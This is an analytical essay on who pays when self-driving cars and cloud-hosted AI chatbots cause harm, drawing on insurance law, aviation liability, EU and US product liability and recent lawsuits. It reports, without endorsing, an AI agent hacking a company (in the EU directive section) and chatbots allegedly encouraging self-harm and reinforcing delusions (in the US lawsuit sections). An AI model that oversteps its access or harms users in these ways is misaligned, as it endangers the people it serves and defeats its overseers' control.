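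Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first, without anyone having to prove a defect, and can then claim the money back from the maker. This helps the victim, who needs money soon, and leaves the dispute over the software to the insurer, which can afford engineers and may have seen the same fault in other claims.

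The incentive remains only if the insurer can recover its payout from the maker. American insurers usually do this by subrogation, which means taking over the legal rights of the person they have paid. Changing Lanes reported that Mercedes-Benz's US terms for Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, made the customer's insurance pay first and waived subrogation. Under terms like these, motorists pay for the maker's mistakes through their premiums, and the maker saves less by fixing them.

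### The Graves Amendment

Before 2005, a rental company in a state with an owner-liability law could owe millions because a customer drove badly. Congress ended this with the Graves Amendment, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Rented or leased motor vehicle safety and responsibility*. A company in the business of renting or leasing vehicles is no longer liable "by reason of being the owner" for harm that occurs during the rental. The company loses this protection if it, or an affiliate under common control with it, was negligent or committed a crime. States can still require rental companies to carry insurance, and courts still allow claims that a company maintained a car badly.

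The rule makes sense when the customer drives. Hertz can check the brakes, but it can't stop a customer from speeding, and making it pay would mostly raise rental prices. The rule still reduces safety somewhat, because a company that isn't liable for its customers has less reason to turn away the worst drivers, and because rentals are cheap relative to the harm they cause.

A robotaxi passenger doesn't take possession of the car, so the ride looks more like a taxi journey than a rental. Even if a court called it a rental, the amendment would block only claims against the company as owner, and the pedestrian would be suing over the company's own negligence or defective product. Waymo therefore gets little protection from the amendment when it owns, develops and runs the cars itself.

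The amendment matters more when those roles are split. Suppose an investment fund owns 4,000 robotaxis and leases them to an operating company with few assets. If the fund and the operator are unrelated, the fund is protected even when the operator is negligent. If they belong to the same corporate group, the operator's negligence removes the protection. But a software defect that involves no negligence by anyone in the group might leave the protection in place. The pedestrian could then win against an operator that can't pay and be unable to collect against the cars.

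Ordinary rentals of self-driving cars would leave another gap, because the renter wasn't driving and the amendment shields the rental company. An injured pedestrian would have to prove a defect. Mackey (2016), writing in *Autonomous Vehicles* as corporate counsel for Hertz, anticipated some of this and warned that the amendment might need updating or might be "at risk overall".

The shield seems right for a bank or fund that only finances cars. It fits badly when a company that calls itself a lessor also decides where the cars go and whether they run in fog, because the justification for the shield was that the customer made those decisions. A sensible amendment would protect owners only while another identifiable, adequately insured party has operational control.

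### Making the manufacturer pay

Abraham and Rabin propose to avoid most of these disputes by making manufacturers pay for nearly every injury that highly automated cars cause. They call the plan Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility and model it on workers' compensation, under which American employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault.

A federal fund would compensate anyone hurt in an accident "arising out of the operation" of a Level 4 or Level 5 car, Level 5 being a car that can drive anywhere a person could. The victim wouldn't have to prove a defect. The fund would pay:

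- medical expenses without an overall limit, apart from small co-payments
- up to $1 million in lost wages
- up to $500,000 for pain and other non-financial losses from lasting injuries
- up to $1 million to the heirs of someone killed.

In exchange, victims would lose the right to sue manufacturers and their parts suppliers, except for punitive damages after egregious misconduct. They could still sue outsiders such as hackers. The fund wouldn't cover injuries caused by an owner's own negligence, such as failing to install updates, but the fund would have to prove that negligence. It also wouldn't cover a pedestrian who stepped directly in front of a car.

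Manufacturers would finance the fund, at first according to market share and later according to how much the fund had paid out for each manufacturer's cars. The later formula creates the safety incentive, because under the earlier one a manufacturer that halved its injury rate would share the saving with all its competitors.

The main argument for charging manufacturers is that they control how the car drives. Passengers can't make the car brake sooner, so charging them for accidents would affect safety only indirectly. Buyers would have to compare insurance quotes for different models and choose accordingly, and the manufacturer would have to work out that it was losing sales because of premiums. A manufacturer that pays directly can compare the cost of a precaution with the injuries it prevents. It also has a reason to fund research into accidents that nobody yet knows how to avoid, whereas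 negligence law gives it little reason to do so. The car's price would also include the expected cost of injuries, as product prices generally do under strict liability.

Lower legal fees are another argument for no-fault compensation. Abraham and Rabin cite a 1987 study in which legal fees consumed 45 cents of every dollar spent on motor accident lawsuits, and a 1991 estimate of about 7 cents for a true no-fault system. These figures are old, and lawsuits over software could easily cost more than those over whether a driver ran a red light.

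The main alternative Abraham and Rabin reject is the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld's proposal to protect a manufacturer from design-defect claims if it warned buyers of the remaining risk and testing showed its car to be at least twice as safe as conventional ones. This rule is predictable, but it removes much of the incentive to improve beyond the threshold. A car that halved crashes would qualify even if competitors had cut theirs by 90%, leaving it with five times their crash rate. Abraham and Rabin point out that a chainsaw guard can be defective even if the saw is twice as safe as one with no guard.

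The plan's starting point is a weakness, at least for fleets, because the plan would take effect only when a quarter of all registered vehicles are highly automated. With nearly 300 million vehicles registered in the United States, that means more than 70 million automated ones. A city could rely on robotaxis for much of its traffic long before then, and injured pedestrians there would still have to prove defects. Counting miles rather than registrations would help, since private cars are parked most of the time.

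### Keeping the operator or owner liable

The plan also fits private cars better than fleets. A manufacturer can make software cautious in fog, but a fleet operator can keep the cars in the depot. If the manufacturer pays for every injury, an operator that earns fares in bad weather has less reason to keep its cars off the road. Abraham and Rabin expect victims to keep the right to sue a ride company for its own poor conduct, such as neglected maintenance. That right gives operators a reason to keep sensors clean, but less reason to limit how many cars they run, because negligence law doesn't penalize an operator for running too many cars if it runs them carefully.

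It seems better for the victim to claim from the fleet operator first. The operator's name is on the car, it controls how the car is used, and it can write a contract that makes the developer cover losses caused by bad software. If the operator's insurance is inadequate, the developer should owe the rest.

The case for making the manufacturer pay is much stronger when the car is privately owned. A Cybercab owner has no steering wheel and no bargaining power over the contract. Charging the owner for crashes would discourage needless trips, but a manufacturer that pays for them can do the same by charging the owner per mile. Britain's rule that the insurer pays first is a reasonable compromise if the manufacturer can't use its contract to remove the insurer's right to recover the money.

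### Whether accepting liability shows that a car is safe

Changing Lanes argues that regulators can learn how safe a driverless car is by checking whether its developer will accept liability for it in a contract, which is much easier than auditing a neural network. A developer will agree to pay for crashes if it trusts its software, and will otherwise look for somebody else to blame.

This reasoning holds when the promise is expensive for unsafe firms. Suppose a safe developer's crashes cost $1,000 per car each year and an unsafe developer's cost $5,000, and that a reputation for safety is worth $3,000 per car to either. If the law makes neither pay, only the safe developer gains by promising to pay. But if the law already makes both pay 90% of their crash costs, a promise adds only the remaining 10%, which costs the safe developer $100 and the unsafe one $500. Both will promise, so the regulator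 can't tell which is safe.

By that test, the companies' terms are disappointing. Waymo (2023) limits its liability to riders to the price of the ride, except for injuries caused by its negligence or by a defect, which the law would usually make it pay for anyway. If a car slid on ice that no sensor could have detected, a passenger who paid $18 could claim at most $18 under the terms. Riders also agree to private arbitration instead of a jury trial unless they opt out within 30 days. Changing Lanes describes Waymo as accepting liability in its contracts, but under its terms for riders, Waymo commits to considerably less than paying for every crash under the software's control.

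Tesla's *FSD (Supervised) Rideshare Terms of Service*, which cover rides with a safety driver at the wheel, cap its total liability at the fare or $100, whichever is greater, and list no exception for injuries. According to Slashdot, its robotaxi terms of June 2025 had the same cap. American courts often refuse to let a transport company limit liability for its own negligence this way, so an injured rider may well recover more than the cap. The clause could still discourage riders who believe it from making a claim. Tesla requires drivers of its ordinary cars to supervise the software, yet Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that the company's advertising features a 93-year-old who relies on it.

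Mercedes, which once seemed the best example of a carmaker accepting liability, has limited what it accepts. *Mercedes to accept legal responsibility for accidents involving self-driving cars* reported that the company would take full responsibility for crashes caused by faults in its technology, but only until the driver took over after a 10-second warning. It wouldn't cover a driver who failed to take over in time. Mercedes-Benz USA's later *DRIVE PILOT* terms are narrower still. They require users to take control when the car prompts them or when "obvious circumstances" call for it, so Mercedes could blame a driver who was watching a film, even though the product allowed it.

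Mercedes has since withdrawn the system in the United States, where it was the only one that let owners of private cars take their eyes off the road (Dnistran, *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*). WardsAuto reports that the 2026 S-Class has a driver-assistance system instead, so the driver is responsible throughout. According to S&P Global (2026), carmakers' plans for Level 3 and for advanced Level 2 systems have diverged because makers are liable at Level 3 and above. If so, the threat of liability is affecting which products exist. It may be keeping unready software off the road, or it may be encouraging carmakers to sell nearly the same software in a form that leaves the driver responsible.

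Waymo ranks above Tesla on contract terms and also has the better safety record. Across 170.7 million driverless miles to the end of 2025, it reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. But that record is far better evidence of safety than the contract, and two companies are too few to show that contract terms predict safety. A promise to pay is also hard to interpret, because a rich company can afford to make one for a mediocre product and a company with no assets has nothing to lose by making one.

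Changing Lanes goes further and proposes refusing permits to developers that don't accept full liability. This is better than judging developers by whether they promise to accept it. If every permit holder must accept liability, acceptance no longer helps tell developers apart, but victims have someone who must pay, and developers with dangerous software have a reason to stay out. Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor argued in 2012 that strict manufacturer liability could make small companies uninsurable and leave the market to big ones. Changing Lanes replies that insurers find a predictable duty easier to price than an occasional enormous verdict. That is plausible, but it does little for a start-up with no crash history for insurers to examine.

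### When an airliner crashes

Aviation has had longer than driverless cars to divide liability among owners, operators and manufacturers. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, passengers on most international flights claim compensation from the airline, whose liability has two tiers.

The airline must pay proven losses from an accident, up to 151,880 Special Drawing Rights per passenger, whether or not it was at fault. Special Drawing Rights are a unit based on several major currencies, and this threshold, in force since December 28, 2024, is worth roughly $200,000. The airline must also pay losses above the threshold unless it proves that it wasn't negligent or that a third party was solely to blame. If a passenger's death costs the family $1.5 million, the airline owes about $200,000 regardless of fault, and the other $1.3 million unless it proves one of those defenses.

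Reversing the burden of proof promotes safety in a way that ordinary negligence law doesn't, by giving airlines a reason to keep good maintenance records as well as do good work. An airline with poor records may lose a case about a flight on which the maintenance was fine. The same rule would suit robotaxis, whose operators also hold most of the evidence. The convention lets airlines reduce a payment when the passenger's own negligence contributed to the injury, and it rules out punitive damages.

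An airline that has paid compensation can seek the money from the aircraft's maker if a defect caused the crash. Families can also sue the maker directly under product liability law. The airline has a harder time recovering the value of the lost aircraft, because American law generally doesn't let commercial buyers use product liability claims for damage to the product itself. They have to rely on the purchase contract and their insurance. A maker with strong bargaining power can negotiate a sale contract that rules out some of the claims against it.

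In 2021, Boeing agreed to accept liability for compensating the families of those killed when Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in 2019, and the families gave up their claims for punitive damages. The agreement spared the families a long fight over fault, but Boeing's acceptance of liability should not be taken as evidence that the aircraft had been safe.

The convention doesn't protect people on the ground, the aviation equivalent of pedestrians. In most American states they have to prove negligence or a defect. Britain's Civil Aviation Act 1982 makes the aircraft's owner strictly liable to them, but if the owner has leased the aircraft out without crew for more than 14 days, the liability moves to the lessee. US federal law similarly shields an aircraft's owner or lessor unless it had actual possession or operational control. These rules match liability to control more closely than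 the Graves Amendment does, because they depend on who was running the aircraft rather than on whether the owner rents vehicles as a business.

### When a small private plane crashes

Much like someone suing a private motorist, a passenger injured in a private plane has to prove that the pilot was negligent, for example by taking off into a storm. Federal law doesn't require private pilots to carry liability insurance, and the pilot often dies in the crash and leaves a modest estate. Lawyers therefore have good reason to look for a defect so that they can sue a manufacturer.

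Small aircraft can fly for decades, so by the 1980s their makers faced claims over planes they had sold a generation earlier. American production of light aircraft fell from nearly 18,000 in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Manufacturers blamed lawsuits, although recession and a glut of used planes also hurt sales. Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which bars most claims against the maker once an aircraft is 18 years old, provided it has fewer than 20 seats and wasn't in scheduled passenger service. Each replacement part gets its own 18-year period. The exceptions include claims by people who weren't aboard, such as a pedestrian hit by the plane.

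Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that aircraft were less likely to have an accident after they passed the age of 18, even though the maker no longer had to pay for their defects. The behaviour of pilots and owners suggested that they took more care once they could not count on compensation from the maker. Pilots could still decide not to fly, whereas the maker could do little about the design of a plane it had sold 18 years before.

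A driverless car reverses both of those conditions. Its developer can change the driving software years after the sale, and its owner has almost no precautions left to take. An 18-year cutoff for driving software would therefore remove one of the developer's incentives to keep the car safe. Restarting the 18 years with every update, similar to the rule for replacement parts, could fix this.

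## Who pays when cloud-hosted AI causes harm

Product liability law developed around machines that break, but chatbots usually cause harm when people act on their answers. The business offering the chatbot often rents the AI from another company, so a claim may pass through several contracts before it reaches anyone who could correct the model.

Suppose an American woman books a holiday in Zambia through a small travel agency. The agency pays $6,000 a year to use a developer's cloud-hosted model for the chatbot on its website. She asks the chatbot whether she and her husband need malaria tablets, and it wrongly answers that the area is free of malaria. Both fall ill. Her hospital bills and lost wages come to $250,000, and his to $50,000.

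### From the customer to the agency

The agency is the obvious party to sue. It offered the chatbot under its own name, and she can argue that it was negligent to give customers health information without checking it.

The agency is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer about C$650. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. The decision doesn't bind American courts, but I expect most of them would agree that a company is responsible for its own website.

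The agency's better defence is that the customer was careless, since many travellers know to ask a doctor about malaria. Most American states reduce a victim's damages by her share of the fault, so she would receive $150,000 if a jury found her 40% to blame. Many of those states award nothing once her share reaches 50% or 51%, and a few other states award nothing if she was at fault at all.

### From the agency to the developer

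If the agency pays, it will want to recover the money from the developer, whose model produced the false answer, but its contract probably limits its ability to do so. OpenAI's standard business terms and usage policies, as of late 2025, are an example. They include indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses from certain kinds of claim.

| Term | What it provided | Effect on the agency |
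|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | Limited liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months | It could recover at most $6,000 |
| Developer's indemnity | Covered claims that the service infringed intellectual property | No help with a malaria claim |
| Customer's indemnity | Made the business cover claims arising from its own application | It might have to reimburse the developer |
| Usage policy | Barred tailored medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement | Answering the question might have broken the rules |

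An agency that paid the woman $250,000 could therefore recover 2.4% of it. If she sued the developer instead and won, the developer could demand the money from the agency under the customer's indemnity, which contracts of this kind often exclude from the cap. Either way, the agency bears the loss until its money runs out.

There are some good reasons for this. The agency chose to offer travellers a general-purpose model, and it could have told the chatbot to refuse health questions. The developer can't inspect every website that uses its model, and it would have to charge far more than $6,000 a year to cover losses of this size.

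But only the developer can correct the model itself. If the same error about malaria led to a $250,000 claim against each of 1,000 agencies, their losses would total $250 million, and the developer would owe them at most $6 million under the caps. The contract protects the developer most when a fault in the model affects many customers. The developer would still lose business over such a failure, and that loss may worry it more than the $6 million.

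Large customers can negotiate better terms, but a small agency usually accepts the standard ones. Individuals get even less protection. OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025 capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid in the past year, whichever was greater, so they limited someone harmed by malaria advice from the free version of ChatGPT to $100. A court might refuse to apply that cap to a serious injury, as it might with Tesla's similar cap for passengers.

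### People who never accepted the terms

The husband never used the chatbot or agreed to anything. The companies' contract can determine which of them finally bears his $50,000 loss, but it can't limit what he recovers or stop him from suing either one. He still has to prove that the company he sues owed him a duty of care and caused his illness.

In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the son's delusions. The lawsuit raises the same issue, because OpenAI's terms with the son can't determine what the company owes his mother's estate.

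Warnings to users can still weaken a third party's case. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, although Walters had never agreed to them, and because the journalist had not believed the claim.

### Europe's Product Liability Directive

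The couple would have a stronger position against both companies if they lived in Spain and had booked through a Spanish agency. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product. Its recitals, which explain how to read the law, extend this to software that people reach through the cloud and treat AI developers as manufacturers. The agency would probably be a manufacturer too, since it had the chatbot built with the developer's model as a component and put its own name on it. The couple could then claim the whole sum from either company, and no contract or national ceiling could reduce it.

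#### Whether advice is a product

The biggest uncertainty for chatbots is whether their answers count as information, which the directive's recitals exclude. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though its bad advice had injured a reader. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes.

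A chatbot's false sentence about malaria seems different from one in a newspaper, though a developer could argue otherwise. A newspaper prints words that a person has already written, whereas a chatbot produces its answer by running software, and under the recitals software can cause damage "through its execution". Until a court decides, someone hurt by a chatbot has a weaker claim than someone hit by a car whose software failed to brake.

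The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damaged property and destroyed personal data. So if the chatbot had wrongly said that no visa was needed and the couple had lost a $4,000 holiday, they would have to rely on contract or consumer law. Companies can't claim under it, which excludes victims like the AI company that one of OpenAI's agents hacked in July 2026.

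#### Defects that arrive with an update

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Under the new directive, this defence fails if the defect came from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, and that cause was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates.

Suppose the model answered malaria questions correctly in January, an update in March made it unreliable, and the couple travelled in April. The developer can't defend itself by showing that the January version was reliable. A carmaker may avoid liability if an owner ignored a safety update, but the user of a cloud-hosted model has nothing to install. The agency might share the blame if it kept using an old version after the developer offered a corrected one.

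Control also affects the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. To use it, a manufacturer must show that scientific and technical knowledge was too limited to reveal the defect throughout the time it controlled the product. A cloud developer learns from its users every day, so it will struggle to show this for a fault that has already appeared in other people's conversations. Member states may also remove the defence for some products.

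Claims generally expire ten years after a product goes on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification, including one made by a software update, restarts the period, but a routine fix doesn't. A chatbot released before 9 December 2026 could therefore come under the new directive at its next major upgrade. The restart rule is close to the one for replacement parts in American aviation law.

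#### Getting the evidence

The couple would have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but most of the evidence would be on servers they don't control. If they showed that their claim was plausible, a court could order the companies to disclose relevant evidence in a form the couple could understand, while protecting trade secrets. Useful records would include the conversation, the model version and similar complaints from other users.

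If a company failed to disclose the evidence, the court would presume that the product was defective. It could also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity made either excessively difficult to prove and the couple showed that it was likely. They wouldn't have to explain how the model worked internally. The company could try to rebut the presumption, so these rules are less harsh on developers than they first look.

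#### Developers outside Europe

Many of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese. A foreign manufacturer remains liable itself, but the directive also gives victims someone in Europe to sue:

1. The importer, or the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU.
2. If there is neither, a company that handles tasks such as storing and dispatching the product.
3. If no responsible company in the EU can be identified, a distributor that fails to name one within a month of being asked. Some online marketplaces come under the same rule.

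This list suits physical goods better than cloud software, which isn't stored in warehouses. The couple could sue the Spanish agency. But a Spaniard who used an American chatbot directly might have only the authorized representative to sue. The EU's AI Act requires many foreign model developers to appoint one.

The directive helps the agency less. A company that has paid a victim can try to recover the money from others who were liable, but national law governs that claim, and the ban on liability caps protects only the injured person. The agency might have to pay the couple $300,000 while its $6,000 cap still limits what it can recover. Europe has made it easier for victims to get compensation, but it has not ensured that the company that can fix the model bears the cost.

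### Whether software is a product in America

American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. It held that product liability didn't extend to the ideas in a book, but suggested that faulty software might be different. No American jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026).

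The most important private case so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

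By that distinction, the woman in the malaria case should complain less about the false sentence than about the design that allowed it, for example its lack of any check on health questions.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI for strict liability and negligence over their son's suicide. OpenAI denied causing the death and argued that he had broken its terms, including by using ChatGPT without parental consent. I find the argument about its terms unpersuasive when the company could foresee the misuse and can change the product at any time. In Europe, manufacturers have to allow for some foreseeable misuse, including by children.

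By October 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

### The states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's complaint (2026) has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 for each violation of consumer protection law, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted one for each of 50,000 misled users, the maximum would be $500 million.

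On October 14, eight more states separately sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of misleading the public about safety testing while ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged users to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and continues to improve them.

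A state's consumer protection suit largely avoids the dispute over whether software is a product, because the state can focus on what the company told its customers. Penalties generally go to the state, though, so an injured user may still have to bring a separate claim.

These suits could affect safety more through court orders than through penalties. Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from presenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting children's data without parental consent, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market, according to the October suits. OpenAI could apply any court-ordered change to every user's chatbot at once.

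The same control lets a company change the product while a case is under way. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune noted that the incidents in the October suits may all predate it. The states doubt that the new version is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections didn't work as intended.

### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

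Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a rule for dividing fault between the company that builds an AI system and the one that uses it. The rule applies only to discrimination claims over automated decisions in seven areas, such as jobs, housing, lending and insurance. It wouldn't help the couple with malaria, and the bill doesn't change product liability law.

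Suppose a lender's scoring system unlawfully discriminates against an applicant, who wins $100,000. The court finds the lender 70% at fault and the developer 30%, so the developer owes $30,000. The law does not create new joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any party at fault. If the lender is bankrupt, the applicant would get only $30,000 unless existing law provides for such liability.

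The law also voids indemnity clauses that shift the cost of a company's own discriminatory conduct, so the developer can't use its contract to make the lender pay the $30,000. Both companies can still buy insurance. This is nearly the reverse of the travel agency's position and keeps some of the cost with the company that can correct the system.

A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or agreed to. This rule is fair when a lender misuses a tool built for something else, but it gives developers a reason to describe their products narrowly. Counting marketing as well as documentation partly guards against this. General-purpose chatbots fall outside the law if nobody markets or configures them for decisions such as lending and their usage policies forbid that use.

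### How mock jurors divide the blame

In an American negligence case, a jury often decides each party's share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people divide fault when AI is involved, in an experiment published in November 2026. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each of them two of four invented cases, for a total of 398 sets of answers. The cases concerned a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

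Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer. The researchers then told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned different legal rules and saw on a live calculator how their percentages affected the money.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one of them. One participant's answers about the leaked manuscript show what could happen next.

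| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the deployer took over the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If all three shares grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Actual second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the loss were $100,000 and the victim's damages fell in proportion to her share of the fault, this change would reduce them from $90,000 to $75,000. The deployer, although responsible for running the AI system, received less blame when the system was no longer included.

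Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage. If the deployer is expected to take over the AI's whole share of the blame, blame leaked to the victim or user in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). If everyone else's share is expected to rise proportionally, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). The first standard matches an employer's vicarious liability. The second is better for judging whether people became harsher toward the victim or user, since proportional scaling accounts for most of the apparent leakage.

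Those 26 answers are about 7% of the usable ones. Some may reflect people changing their minds when asked twice, which the experiment can't rule out because no comparison group answered again with the AI system still included. Every participant had a university degree, and none deliberated with other jurors. The experiment shows that leakage can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often it would happen in real juries.

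The weight-loss case is the closest to the malaria example. A user passed on a chatbot's diet plan to a friend with kidney problems, who ignored advice to see a doctor and was harmed. In the second round, participants gave the friend an average of 64% of the blame. The researchers wrote the case so that the deployer did nothing to cause the harm, but the result should still worry anyone suing over advice they could have checked. If the woman with malaria were assigned 64% of the blame, she would recover $90,000 in some states and nothing in many others.

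Learning the legal rules had little effect on people's answers. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold at which the rule would have changed who paid, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that states could make careless deployers and users jointly and severally liable without tempting juries to invent fault. Joint and several liability would protect victims when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victims themselves.

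The experiment treats the developer and deployer as one party, on the grounds that two companies can divide the loss by contract. This assumption is reasonable for Microsoft and OpenAI, but much less so for a travel agency that accepted standard terms it couldn't change.

### When someone has altered an open-weight model

If the agency had instead downloaded an open-weight model, trained it to sound more confident and run it on its own server, the agency would be responsible for nearly everything, and there might be no developer to share the cost.

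In Europe, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. They can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part they didn't change. This will be difficult with an AI model, unlike a bicycle with new brakes and an old frame, because further training can affect the model's answers on any subject.

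The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects, but the original developer is not. The directive does apply to developers who charge for the software or, with some exceptions, collect personal data in exchange for it. It is less clear whether it applies to a company that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid cloud service.

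Even a commercial developer could argue that the defect didn't exist when it released the model. It might still be able to publish a corrected version, which the directive treats as a form of control, but it couldn't make the agency install that version. Under Colorado's law, an earlier developer likewise no longer counts as a developer if an unrelated company modifies the system in a way that changes its intended use.

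In the United States, the couple could sue the agency for negligence. They could also try to sue the original developer for releasing a model that was too easy to make dangerous, but makers have traditionally had a strong defence when someone else substantially altered their product. If an anonymous hobbyist had altered the model and posted it online, the couple might never identify that person, let alone collect $300,000.

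### Whether insurance covers the loss

Whether the couple get anything may depend on the agency's insurance. Older business liability policies often don't mention AI, which leaves room to argue that they cover it. Insurers have started to exclude it explicitly. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that each insurer can choose to use. The broadest one for general liability policies removes cover for injury and property damage as well as for harms such as defamation.

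Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay for losses when an AI system fails to perform as expected. An insurer that tests a system before covering it can charge careless companies more.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious. Car insurance works largely because drivers mostly crash independently of each other. But if 1,000 agencies rely on the same model, a single fault could produce claims from all of them in the same month, and covering more agencies would only increase the total.

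An agency with few assets and an insurance policy that excludes AI is much like an uninsured driver. Unlike California's driverless-car companies, an American business that puts a chatbot on its website generally doesn't have to show that it could pay damages. Requiring insurance would protect people like the husband, if insurers would sell it at a price a small agency could afford.

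## How licences divide duties between maker, operator and user

Even a company that can't pay damages may fear losing its right to operate, and licensing relies on that fear. A regulator sets the duties before anyone gets hurt, checks that an applicant can carry them out, and can stop a licensed company from operating if it fails to do so. Licensing also settles who must do what, which a court may otherwise have to work out years after an accident.

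### Three approvals behind an airline flight

For an airline flight in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the aircraft's design, the airline and the pilots.

The maker needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design. To get one, the maker shows through analysis, ground tests and test flights that the aircraft meets the safety standards, including when parts fail. The maker also writes the flight manual and maintenance instructions, so the approval depends on assumptions about how other people will fly and service the aircraft.

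The airline needs an operating certificate, and the FAA lists the aircraft types, areas and kinds of flight it covers. The certificate gives the airline operational control, the authority over starting, conducting and ending a flight. On scheduled flights, the airline exercises much of this authority through a dispatcher, who works on the ground and holds a separate licence. These flights can't leave unless the captain and the dispatcher both believe they can go safely. An airline may hire another company to service its aircraft, but it keeps primary responsibility for their airworthiness.

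Since 2018, US airlines have also had to run a safety management system. The airline names an executive who is accountable for safety, looks for hazards before it changes anything important, and checks afterwards whether its precautions are working. An airline adding a mountain airport, for instance, has to assess the approach, decide what extra training or weather limits its crews need, and monitor the flights. In 2024 the FAA extended this duty to charter operators and some aircraft makers, and gave most of them until 2027 to comply.

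The pilot's licence covers individual skill, and pilots also need medical approval. The captain has final authority over the aircraft and may break almost any flight rule in an emergency. A captain who gives in to pressure to fly a defective plane can lose that licence, which is a good reason to refuse.

### What private pilots decide for themselves

The FAA regulates airlines under Part 121 of its rules and most private flying under Part 91. Part 91 doesn't require an operating certificate, so most of the duties an airline would have fall on the pilot and the aircraft's owner.

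| | Airline (Part 121) | Private flying (Part 91) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to fly | Captain and dispatcher together | Pilot |
| Pilot's experience | Usually at least 1,500 flight hours | At least 40 hours for most private licences |
| Later checks | At least once a year | A review with an instructor every two years |
| Crew | At least two pilots | Usually one |
| Rest | Legal limits on working hours | Pilot's own judgement |
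| Maintenance | Continuous programme run by the airline | Owner's responsibility, with a yearly inspection |
| Safety management system | Required | Not required |

A private pilot qualified for instrument flying may legally take off in fog too thick to see the end of the runway. An airline crew has to wait until visibility reaches a set minimum.

### How much safer airlines are

US accident statistics compare airlines with general aviation. The *Statistical Reviews* of the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates crashes, define general aviation as all civil flying outside Part 121 (airlines) and Part 135 (charter and small commuter flights). Most general aviation is non-commercial flying under Part 91.

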